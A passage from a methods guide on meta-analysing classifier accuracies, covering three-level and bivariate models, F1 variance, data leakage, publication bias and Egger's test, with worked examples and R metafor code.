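*Prognostic risk models for incident hypertension* (Schjerven, Lindseth and colleagues, 2024) reviews models that predict which healthy people will develop high blood pressure. It analyses machine learning and traditional regression models separately. It also pools tests of the Framingham risk model, an established formula, on new populations.

| | Machine learning | Traditional regression | Framingham model |
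|---|---|---|---|
| Results | 53 | 46 | 19 |
| Studies | 13 | 39 | 16 |
| Pooled AUC | 0.817 | 0.779 | 0.761 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.767 to 0.858 | 0.762 to 0.795 | 0.722 to 0.795 |
| 95% prediction interval | 0.547 to 0.943 | 0.660 to 0.865 | 0.571 to 0.883 |
| Share of heterogeneity between studies | 60% | 90% | Set to 90% |

For machine learning, the three-level model fitted much better than a two-level model (p < 0.0001). It also kept each study's weight between 5.6% and 9.0%, although some studies supplied far more results than others. Schjerven and colleagues do not report a two-level AUC, but the published intervals imply a total standard deviation of about 0.6 on the logit scale. With that standard deviation, treating all 53 results as independent would give a confidence interval of about 0.79 to 0.84, roughly half as wide as the published one.

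The prediction interval for performance in a new study runs from barely better than chance to excellent. It would be about as wide in a two-level model with the same total variance, so adding the third level did not make performance in a new study more predictable.

The Framingham formula was the same in every study, yet its AUC ranged from 0.537 to 0.840. This suggests that much of the variation between studies comes from differences in their populations or in how researchers recorded the data. These differences also weaken the comparison between machine learning and regression, since most studies developed only one of the two. Schjerven and colleagues conclude that the benefit of machine learning can be judged only against alternatives tested in the same study.

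They also checked the effect of shared test cases. No study reported the correlations between its sampling errors, so they drew random correlations 1,000 times and refitted the model each time, which hardly changed the estimates.

More seriously, the reviewers accepted AUCs from the development data when a study reported no better-validated AUC. In one study, the best AUC of a boosted-tree model was 0.96 on the development data and 0.87 on a test set. A three-level model treats such optimism as part of the true performance. The reviewers rated none of the machine-learning studies at low risk of bias.

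### Sensitivity and specificity pooled separately

In their 2023 review of wearable devices, Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues also pooled the sensitivity and specificity of classifiers that detect depression. As with accuracy, they fitted separate three-level models to each algorithm's highest and lowest values:

| | Results | Studies | Pooled value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sensitivity | 58 | 29 | 0.87 | 0.79 to 0.92 |
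| Highest specificity | 54 | 28 | 0.93 | 0.87 to 0.97 |
| Lowest sensitivity | 30 | 21 | 0.61 | 0.49 to 0.72 |
| Lowest specificity | 27 | 20 | 0.73 | 0.62 to 0.82 |

The third level let Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues keep several algorithms per study. They report neither the two variances nor a two-level analysis, so readers cannot tell how much the third level changed the results. It did not account for data shared between studies, although 17 of the 54 studies in the review used the same public dataset, Depresjon. Classifiers seemed to work better with one brand of wristband than with another, but Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues point out that all studies of the brand with better results used Depresjon.

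The figures 0.87 and 0.93 may not describe any real classifier, because an algorithm's highest sensitivity and highest specificity can come from different experiments. The experiment with the highest sensitivity may have had a low specificity. Pooling the two measures in separate models also ignores the relationship between them, even if the highest values are not selected.

### The bivariate model

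Suppose three papers test equally good classifiers, each with an AUC of 0.92, on similar patients. They differ only in their thresholds:

| Paper | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| B | Medium | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| C | High | 0.69 | 0.93 |

Separate meta-analyses of sensitivity and specificity would show wide variation in both, as if some classifiers were better than others. Their prediction intervals would also seem to allow a new classifier to score 0.69 on both measures, or 0.93 on both, but no threshold here can produce either result.

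The bivariate model treats each paper's sensitivity and specificity as a pair. On the logit scale, for paper j,

logit sensitivity = μ₁ + u₁ⱼ + sampling error

logit specificity = μ₂ + u₂ⱼ + sampling error

The model has five parameters: two averages, the variances of the deviations u₁ⱼ and u₂ⱼ, and the correlation between those deviations. The two sampling errors are independent because sensitivity is estimated from ill people and specificity from healthy ones. A version for small test sets models the counts of correct answers directly with binomial distributions.

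In the example, the bivariate model would give the same averages as separate models, about 0.85 each, but it would also estimate a correlation close to −1 between sensitivity and specificity. This shows that the papers differ in their thresholds rather than in the quality of their classifiers. The model can also give a region of plausible sensitivity and specificity pairs for a new paper, and this region is long and narrow when the correlation is strong. If classifiers also differ in quality, the correlation is weaker and can be positive.

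When papers use different thresholds, the average pair of sensitivity and specificity is hard to interpret because it doesn't correspond to any particular threshold. A summary ROC curve is then more useful. The hierarchical summary ROC (HSROC) model estimates this curve directly, with parameters for its position and shape.

In *Investigations of Heterogeneity in Diagnostic Test Accuracy Meta-Analysis*, Mischinger, Ernst and colleagues (2026) examined how reviewers use these models, drawing on 100 diagnostic test meta-analyses published in 2024, 24 of which concerned AI. Sixty-one looked for causes of heterogeneity, and the statistical model could be identified in 44 of these. Of the 44, 28 used the bivariate model, 14 used separate models for sensitivity and specificity, and five used the HSROC model (some used more than one). Only seven of the 28 bivariate analyses had the same threshold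 in all studies, so most of their pooled pairs of sensitivity and specificity combine results from different thresholds.

The meta-analyses were small, with a median of ten studies each. Those that found a significant difference between subgroups had tested a median of 5 features, compared with 1.5 for those that tested but found none. The two groups included similar numbers of studies, which suggests that many of the differences were chance findings. Mischinger and colleagues recommend choosing the features in advance.

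Usable pairs of sensitivity and specificity can be scarce. Alizadehasl and colleagues reviewed 67 reports on predicting outcomes after heart-valve replacement, but found only four studies of early mortality with comparable pairs. Their bivariate model gave a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.80. When they restricted the analysis to models that used only preoperative information, sensitivity fell to 0.62 and specificity was 0.81. They call the analysis exploratory, and four pairs are too few to estimate the bivariate model's five parameters.

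### Several pairs per paper

The usual bivariate model assumes one pair per paper. To include several classifiers, the analyst can add a second pair of random effects, as in the three-level model. For classifier i in paper j,

logit sensitivity = μ₁ + u₁ⱼ + w₁ᵢⱼ + sampling error

logit specificity = μ₂ + u₂ⱼ + w₂ᵢⱼ + sampling error

The correlation between sensitivity and specificity can differ between the paper effects u and the classifier effects w. Within a paper, where the patients are the same, a negative correlation probably reflects different thresholds. Between papers, differences in patients also affect the correlation.

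In metafor, each classifier needs two rows, one for each measure. If `tp` and `tn` are the correctly classified positive and negative cases, `pos` and `neg` are the group sizes, and `id` is a unique number for each classifier, the code is:

```r
sens <- escalc(measure = "PLO", xi = tp, ni = pos, data = dat)
spec <- escalc(measure = "PLO", xi = tn, ni = neg, data = dat)
sens$measure <- "sensitivity"
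spec$measure <- "specificity"
long <- rbind(sens, spec)

biv <- rma.mv(yi, vi, mods = ~ 0 + measure,
              random = list(~ measure | study, ~ measure | id),
              struct = c("UN", "UN"), data = long)

robust(biv, cluster = study, clubSandwich = TRUE)
```

The setting `UN` lets each measure have its own variance and estimates the correlation between them. The last line adjusts the standard errors for shared test cases. If a paper reports the same classifier at several thresholds, the pairs of sensitivity and specificity are almost duplicates, so the analyst should keep one threshold, chosen by a rule that does not depend on the results.

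A typical diagnostic review has ten papers, which is rarely enough to estimate this model's eight parameters well. If the correlations are estimated at −1 or 1, or the `profile` curves are flat, the analyst can set the within-paper correlation to zero. As a last resort, the analyst can fit separate three-level models. These can still give reasonable averages, but the analyst should not combine their prediction intervals.

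### F1 scores

The F1 score combines precision and recall. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives,

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

F1 leaves out true negatives, so it is not a proportion of the n test cases, and its denominator changes with the classifier's predictions. Its variance is therefore not p(1 − p)/n. Cappello and colleagues had to exclude two studies from their pooled analysis that reported no AUC, only F1, accuracy, precision and recall.

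The logit scale offers a way round the problem. The odds F1/(1 − F1) equal 2TP/(FP + FN), so the logit of F1 is the logarithm of the ratio of true positives to errors, plus a constant. If the test cases are a random sample, its variance by the delta method is approximately

v = 1/TP + 1/(FP + FN)

For the 200 tweets in the first section, with positive tweets as the category of interest, TP is 102, FP is 22 and FN is 18. F1 is 204/244 = 0.84, and v is 1/102 + 1/40 = 0.035, which gives a 95% interval from 0.78 to 0.88. The binomial formula would give nearly the same width here, but it fails when positive cases are rare. For example, if 100 of 10,000 cases are positive and there are 80 true positives, 20 false negatives and 20 false positives, F1 is 0.80 with a standard error of 0.031, but the binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.004.

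A coder can calculate the numbers of true positives (TP), false positives and false negatives from the precision, the recall and the number of positive cases, n₁. If a paper gives only F1 and n₁, the analyst can assume that precision and recall are equal, so that TP is F1 × n₁ and the number of errors is 2(1 − F1) × n₁. With an F1 of 0.80 and 100 positive cases, this gives v = 0.0375. The true value would be between 0.030 and 0.045, however unequal precision and recall were.

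The extraction table must also record which category counts as positive, because F1 depends on that choice. For the same 200 tweets, F1 is 0.84 for positive tweets and 0.74 for negative ones. Many papers with more than two categories report a macro-averaged F1, the plain average of the categories' scores. Estimating its variance requires the full confusion matrix, which the analyst can use to simulate thousands of test sets and measure how much the average varies across them.

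## Selective reporting and inflated accuracies

A three-level model treats published accuracies as measurements with random errors. If most papers overstate their accuracy, the pooled figure will be too high as well. Let b be the average inflation on the transformed scale. A published effect size is then

y_ij = (μ + b) + u_j + w_ij + e_ij

The random effects u_j and w_ij have mean zero by definition, so they describe how papers and results vary around μ + b. The published accuracies alone are not enough to estimate μ and b separately.

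Inflation that differs between papers increases the between-study variance, but usually by too little to alert the analyst. Suppose true accuracies vary between papers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and inflation averages 5 points with a standard deviation of 3. The observed standard deviation is then only √(10² + 3²) = 10.4 points, but the average is 5 points too high.

Random-effects weights increase the bias in the pooled accuracy if papers with small test sets report the most inflated accuracies. Among the three invented papers in the first section, the one with 100 test cases had 4% of the weight in the common-effect model and 30% in the random-effects model. If its accuracy were 10 points too high, the pooled accuracy would rise by 0.4 points in the common-effect model and by 3 points in the random-effects model.

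### Sources of inflation

Publication bias arises when weak results are less likely to be published than strong ones. A team whose classifier reaches an accuracy of 0.62 may never write it up, or reviewers may reject the paper. Teams that do publish can leave out their weaker classifiers, which produces the best-result bias calculated in the section on extraction.

A team can also tune on the test set by adjusting its classifier until the test accuracy stops improving. The final accuracy then partly reflects quirks of those test cases.

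Leakage is a broader term for any way that information about the test cases reaches the training process. For example, the same tweet may appear in both the training and test sets, or a team may use all the labels to select features before splitting the data.

Small samples do not inflate accuracy by themselves. They make it vary more by chance, which gives selection and tuning more to exploit.

### How common leakage is

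Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

These figures count only known cases, so they don't give the rate of leakage. The essay *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls the total a vast underestimate, because in many fields, systematic checks of a sample of papers find leakage in most of them. Those fields may be worse than average, since people tend to check where they suspect a problem. Still, a meta-analyst should expect some leakage in any collection of classifier papers.

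### How much leakage raises accuracy

The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that run the same classifier on the same data with and without leakage. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, made 600 such comparisons, using eight datasets, three algorithms and five kinds of leakage. Three kinds mattered:

| Kind of leakage | Average increase in AUC (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Replacing categories with their average outcome, test labels included | 2.4 |
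| Selecting features with all labels before splitting | 1.9 |
| Adding copies of 20% of the test cases to the training set | 1.5 |
| Rescaling features with all the data | 0.0 |
| Filling gaps with medians from all the data | −0.1 |

The three harmful kinds raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points on average, but the effect varied widely between datasets and algorithms. Encoding categories with test labels added 9.8 AUC points on one dataset and almost nothing on another, where the AUC without test labels was already 0.997. Copied test cases added 2.6 points for random forests, which can memorise single cases, and 0.7 points for logistic regression.

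Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran similar experiments on 2,047 datasets and measured how some of the effects change with the size of the dataset. The table shows the average increase in AUC:

| Cases in the dataset | Rescaling with all the data | Best of several configurations on the test set | Best of ten random seeds | Duplicating cases of the rarer category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
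| 50 | 0.005 | 0.115 | 0.137 | 0.247 |
| 200 | 0.002 | 0.068 | 0.084 | 0.177 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.048 | 0.056 | 0.079 |
| 10,000 | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.005 | Not measured |

The last row comes from a different, smaller group of datasets. A random seed fixes the random parts of training, such as which cases each tree in a random forest sees. No seed is generally better than another, so the gain from picking the best one is luck, and it nearly disappears with 10,000 cases. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, because the average gain from ten seeds for random forests was 0.045 in Roth's main experiment but 0.016 in another.

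The column overstates the inflation because Roth compared the chosen configuration with one picked at random, and some configurations are better than others. The gain from choosing the best configuration hardly falls after 1,000 cases. With 10,000 cases, luck can explain only a small part of the 0.039 gain, so most of it must be real improvement.

Comparisons between published papers give much larger figures. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) scored 19 papers for leakage. Average accuracy was 80.2% in the five papers with low scores and 95.5% in the 14 with high scores. The difference of 15 points has an interval of about 6 to 24, and the two groups may also differ in patients and methods. However, the review covered predictors that can reveal the diagnosis. Sharma did not test this kind of leakage, which could well raise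 accuracy by more than 2 points.

Papers with data leakage raise the pooled accuracy by roughly their share of the total weight times their average inflation. If they have half the weight, an average inflation of 2 points raises the pooled accuracy by 1 point, and one of 15 points raises it by 7.5.

### Why small studies report higher accuracies

Reported accuracy often falls as the amount of training data grows, although more data should make a properly trained classifier more accurate or leave its accuracy unchanged. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) examines papers on recognising brain disorders, taken from earlier reviews. Of these papers, 31 use brain scans to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. Their average accuracy is 0.93 in the 17 papers with fewer than 100 participants, 0.88 in the six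 with 100 to 199, and 0.84 in the eight with 200 or more.

Saidi and colleagues attribute this pattern to overfitting to the test set and to publication bias, and they built a model of both. A team with n participants obtains the accuracy

y = A + αn^β + w

A is the limit of accuracy as n grows. Both α and β are negative, so αn^β is the shortfall from limited data. The term w is normally distributed with mean ζ/√n, which represents overfitting, and standard deviation c/√n, which represents chance. The team publishes only if y is at least γ_n, a threshold that falls as n rises.

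The average published accuracy is then

A + αn^β + ζ/√n + (c/√n)ψ

where ψ is the number of standard deviations by which the threshold raises the average. It is large when most results fall below the threshold and close to zero when nearly all pass.

In one of their simulated examples, published accuracy falls with sample size although true accuracy rises. The example uses A = 0.78, α = −1.24, β = −0.76, ζ = 0.45 and c = 0.50. With 50 participants, the true accuracy is 0.72. Overfitting adds 0.06 and a publication threshold of 0.80 adds another 0.07, so the average published accuracy is 0.85. With 1,000 participants and a threshold of 0.75, the true accuracy is 0.77. Overfitting adds 0.01 and the threshold adds almost nothing, so the average published accuracy is 0.79.

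Saidi and colleagues estimate the true curve by searching for the parameters that best reproduce the mean and variance of published accuracies at each sample size. For the unknown threshold, they use the lowest accuracy published at neighbouring sample sizes. In simulations, including one where 20 teams selected features before splitting their data, the estimated curves were close to the true ones.

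### Corrected accuracies for brain disorders

For the four tasks based on brain scans, Saidi and colleagues list every paper's accuracy, so simple averages can be set beside their corrected limits:

| Healthy people versus | Papers | Average published accuracy | Average with 200 or more participants | Corrected limit A (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 31 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.88 (0.84 to 0.96) |
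| Schizophrenia | 57 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.73 (0.70 to 0.81) |
| Autism | 17 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.87 (0.80 to 0.93) |
| ADHD | 20 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.59 (0.50 to 0.68) |

They also estimate limits of 0.79 for recognising Alzheimer's disease from speech, 0.76 for other cognitive impairment from speech, and 0.72 for autism from several kinds of data.

The size of the correction ranges from nothing for autism to 17 points for ADHD. Saidi and colleagues check three of the corrected limits against large later studies. A study with a sample of 85,721 reached 0.91 for Alzheimer's disease, and one with 1,100 reached 0.80 for schizophrenia. Both figures lie within the corrected intervals, but they are closer to the uncorrected averages of 0.90 and 0.80 than to the corrected limits. For autism, a study with 1,026 participants reached only 0.75, below the interval. Saidi and colleagues suggest that its classifier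 could be improved, but the correction may equally have been too small, especially as their other estimate for autism is 0.72. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the correction brings the averages closer to the truth.

The model also assumes that all papers on a task follow one learning curve and that their scatter around it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This rules out differences between papers that persist at large sample sizes, which σ²_B measures. The nine ADHD papers with more than 400 participants have accuracies from 0.54 to 0.90. The model allows a standard deviation of at most 0.024 at those sample sizes, which makes a range of 36 percentage points practically impossible. Larger studies may also recruit more varied patients, who are harder to classify, and the model would count the resulting difference in accuracy as bias in the smaller studies.

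The method also needs many published results at each sample size. In the Alzheimer's papers, 20 of the 25 sample sizes occur only once, so they have no variance to match. Saidi and colleagues acknowledge that their theory gives little guidance on how many results are enough. They also removed accuracies below the 0.1 quantile as outliers. This makes the estimates rely even more on the assumed normal distribution, because the model has to infer its lower part from the upper part.

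The pattern itself is the strongest result, and it is reason enough to plot accuracy against sample size in any synthesis. It may not appear in every field. In the deception-detection study, online experiments had larger datasets and higher accuracies than offline ones. In the Twitter sentiment study's full regression, training set size had no clear effect on accuracy.

### Why funnel plots of accuracies mislead

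A funnel plot is the usual first check for publication bias. It plots each effect size against its standard error, with the most precise results at the top. Without bias or other differences between small and large studies, the points should form a symmetrical funnel, because small studies scatter more widely in both directions. If weak results from small studies are missing, one lower corner is empty. Egger's test checks for asymmetry by regressing effect sizes on their standard errors, and Begg's test by correlating the ranks of effect sizes and variances.

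These checks assume that an effect size and its standard error are unrelated when there is no bias. Proportions violate this assumption. Take three classifiers, each tested on 100 cases:

| Accuracy | Standard error, raw scale | Standard error, logit scale | Standard error, plain arcsine scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.046 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.030 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.71 | 0.05 |

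All three test sets are the same size, so their standard errors differ only because their accuracies do, and this relationship is not evidence of missing papers. The highest accuracy has the largest standard error on the logit scale, which looks like publication bias, but the smallest on the raw scale, which looks like the reverse. Using the arcsine scale or plotting accuracy against test set size (n) avoids the problem.

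Large test sets cause another difficulty. They make sampling error negligible in the satellite-image study, so nearly all the horizontal spread in the plot is heterogeneity, and you can tell almost nothing from a result's height about how far chance could have moved it.

Results from the same paper also cluster. The 27 accuracies from the brick-kiln paper average 0.99, so they all sit on the right of the plot and make it lopsided. As Klingwort and colleagues point out, Egger's and Begg's tests assume one independent effect size per study, so they would treat these 27 accuracies as independent.

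Other methods look for a shortage of results that just miss statistical significance, so they require p-values. Papers on classifiers rarely report p-values, and calculating them would not help much, because authors and reviewers are more likely to compare an accuracy with those of earlier classifiers than with chance. For example, an accuracy of 0.60 on 1,600 balanced statements is eight standard errors above chance, but a team may still consider it too poor to publish.

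### Egger's test in a three-level model

The dependence between results is the easiest of these problems to fix. The analyst adds a measure of imprecision as a moderator to the three-level model:

y_ij = μ + β/√n_ij + u_j + w_ij + e_ij

A positive β means that accuracies are higher in small test sets. Using 1/√n instead of the standard error avoids the built-in relation on the raw and logit scales. With the columns from the earlier examples, the code is:

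```r
dat$imprecision <- 1 / sqrt(dat$n)

egger <- rma.mv(yi, vi, mods = ~ imprecision + share,
                random = ~ 1 | study/result,
                data = dat, test = "t", dfs = "contain")

robust(egger, cluster = study, clubSandwich = TRUE)
```

The model includes the majority-class share (`share`) because small datasets may have a different class balance from large ones. An analyst can also leave out the third level and rely on robust standard errors alone, or average the results within each paper and run the ordinary test.

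These versions keep a paper with many results from producing a false alarm, but they have little power. Suppose ten papers have small test sets and ten have large ones, and the papers' average accuracies vary as much as in the satellite-image study. If inflation raises the accuracy of the papers with small test sets from 0.87 to 0.90, the test detects it about one time in ten. The increase would have to be about 10 points, from 0.85 to 0.95, for the test to detect it four times in five. Melissa Rodgers and James Pustejovsky found a similar problem in 2020 when they simulated other kinds of effect size. Tests that ignored dependence raised too many false alarms, and tests that allowed for it often missed selective reporting.

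A significant β may reflect publication bias, but it may also arise because true accuracy differs between small and large studies. The test detects only inflation that shrinks as test sets grow, so β can be near zero even when reported accuracies are inflated. For example, if every team lets near-duplicates of training examples into its test set, accuracies from large test sets may be as inflated as those from small ones.

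The satellite papers may have such a problem, because their random splits could put pixels or images from the same place in both training and test sets. Roth found a related effect in 14 datasets with genuine dates, where random splits gave an AUC 0.023 higher on average than chronological splits. Roth did not measure the effect of dividing neighbouring places between training and test sets. If random splits inflate all 20 accuracies by a similar amount, neither σ²_B nor a funnel plot will show it.

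### How the three syntheses handled selective reporting

Klingwort and colleagues included only peer-reviewed articles and acknowledge that this could make their pooled accuracy too high. Their funnel plot has one band for sampling error alone and another for all the variance components. They write that one may speculate from the plot that there is a slight publication bias, but they draw no firm conclusion, and the reasons above justify that caution.

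Klingwort and colleagues also mention that some careful teams do not report overall accuracy because class imbalance distorts it, so their papers are missing from the collection. They think this more likely lowers the pooled accuracy than inflates it. They would be right if those teams had very imbalanced data and therefore high accuracies. But careful teams may also have less leakage, and therefore lower accuracies, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

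Rohde and colleagues excluded work that was not peer-reviewed and do not discuss publication bias. Their screening for predatory journals may have removed some unreliable accuracies, but it could not add unpublished ones.

Loconte and colleagues did not test for publication bias because papers normally report accuracies without p-values. This rules out methods based on significance, but they had the data to regress accuracy on test-set size. They tried to reduce the bias by including preprints and coding every reported model, but only 18 of the 289 reports in their review were preprints. Even if preprints had accuracies 10 points lower than other reports, including 18 of them would lower an equally weighted average by only 0.6 points. Preprints also reveal little about abandoned projects, because someone still chose to write them up.

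### Whether coding every model removes the bias

Coding every reported model does not recover the models that teams left out of their papers. If some teams report every result and others report only their best, the bias in the pooled accuracy is proportional to the weight of the papers that report only their best. In the satellite-image study, the six papers with a single accuracy have 24% of the weight. If each of those accuracies were the best of several and 5 points too high, the pooled accuracy would be about 1.2 points too high.

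Selection between papers biases the study effects u_j, which average more than zero when only papers with good results are published. Coding ten results from a paper instead of one doesn't remove this bias, because they all share the same u_j. It also doesn't remove the bias from leakage that affects a whole dataset, such as duplicate tweets, because this leakage can inflate the accuracy of every classifier in the paper.

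Including every model can also lower the pooled accuracy for a reason unrelated to bias. Many teams compare a carefully tuned classifier with simple baselines that they barely tuned. An average that includes these baselines does not estimate how well a classifier built for use will perform. A drop in the pooled accuracy after adding them therefore does not measure how much selective reporting had inflated the original estimate.

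A more direct approach is to record how each team could have let test information into training. Useful columns include whether the team split the data before selecting features, checked for duplicates, had the same people or places in both the training and test sets, and chose settings on the test set. The analyst can enter these as moderators or repeat the analysis with only the papers with the lowest risk of leakage, though few may remain.

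The synthesis can also correct the pooled accuracy for different assumed amounts of inflation. For the satellite papers, correcting for an average inflation of 2 points would lower it from 0.89 to 0.87, and correcting for 5 points would lower it to 0.84, below the lower limit of the published confidence interval.
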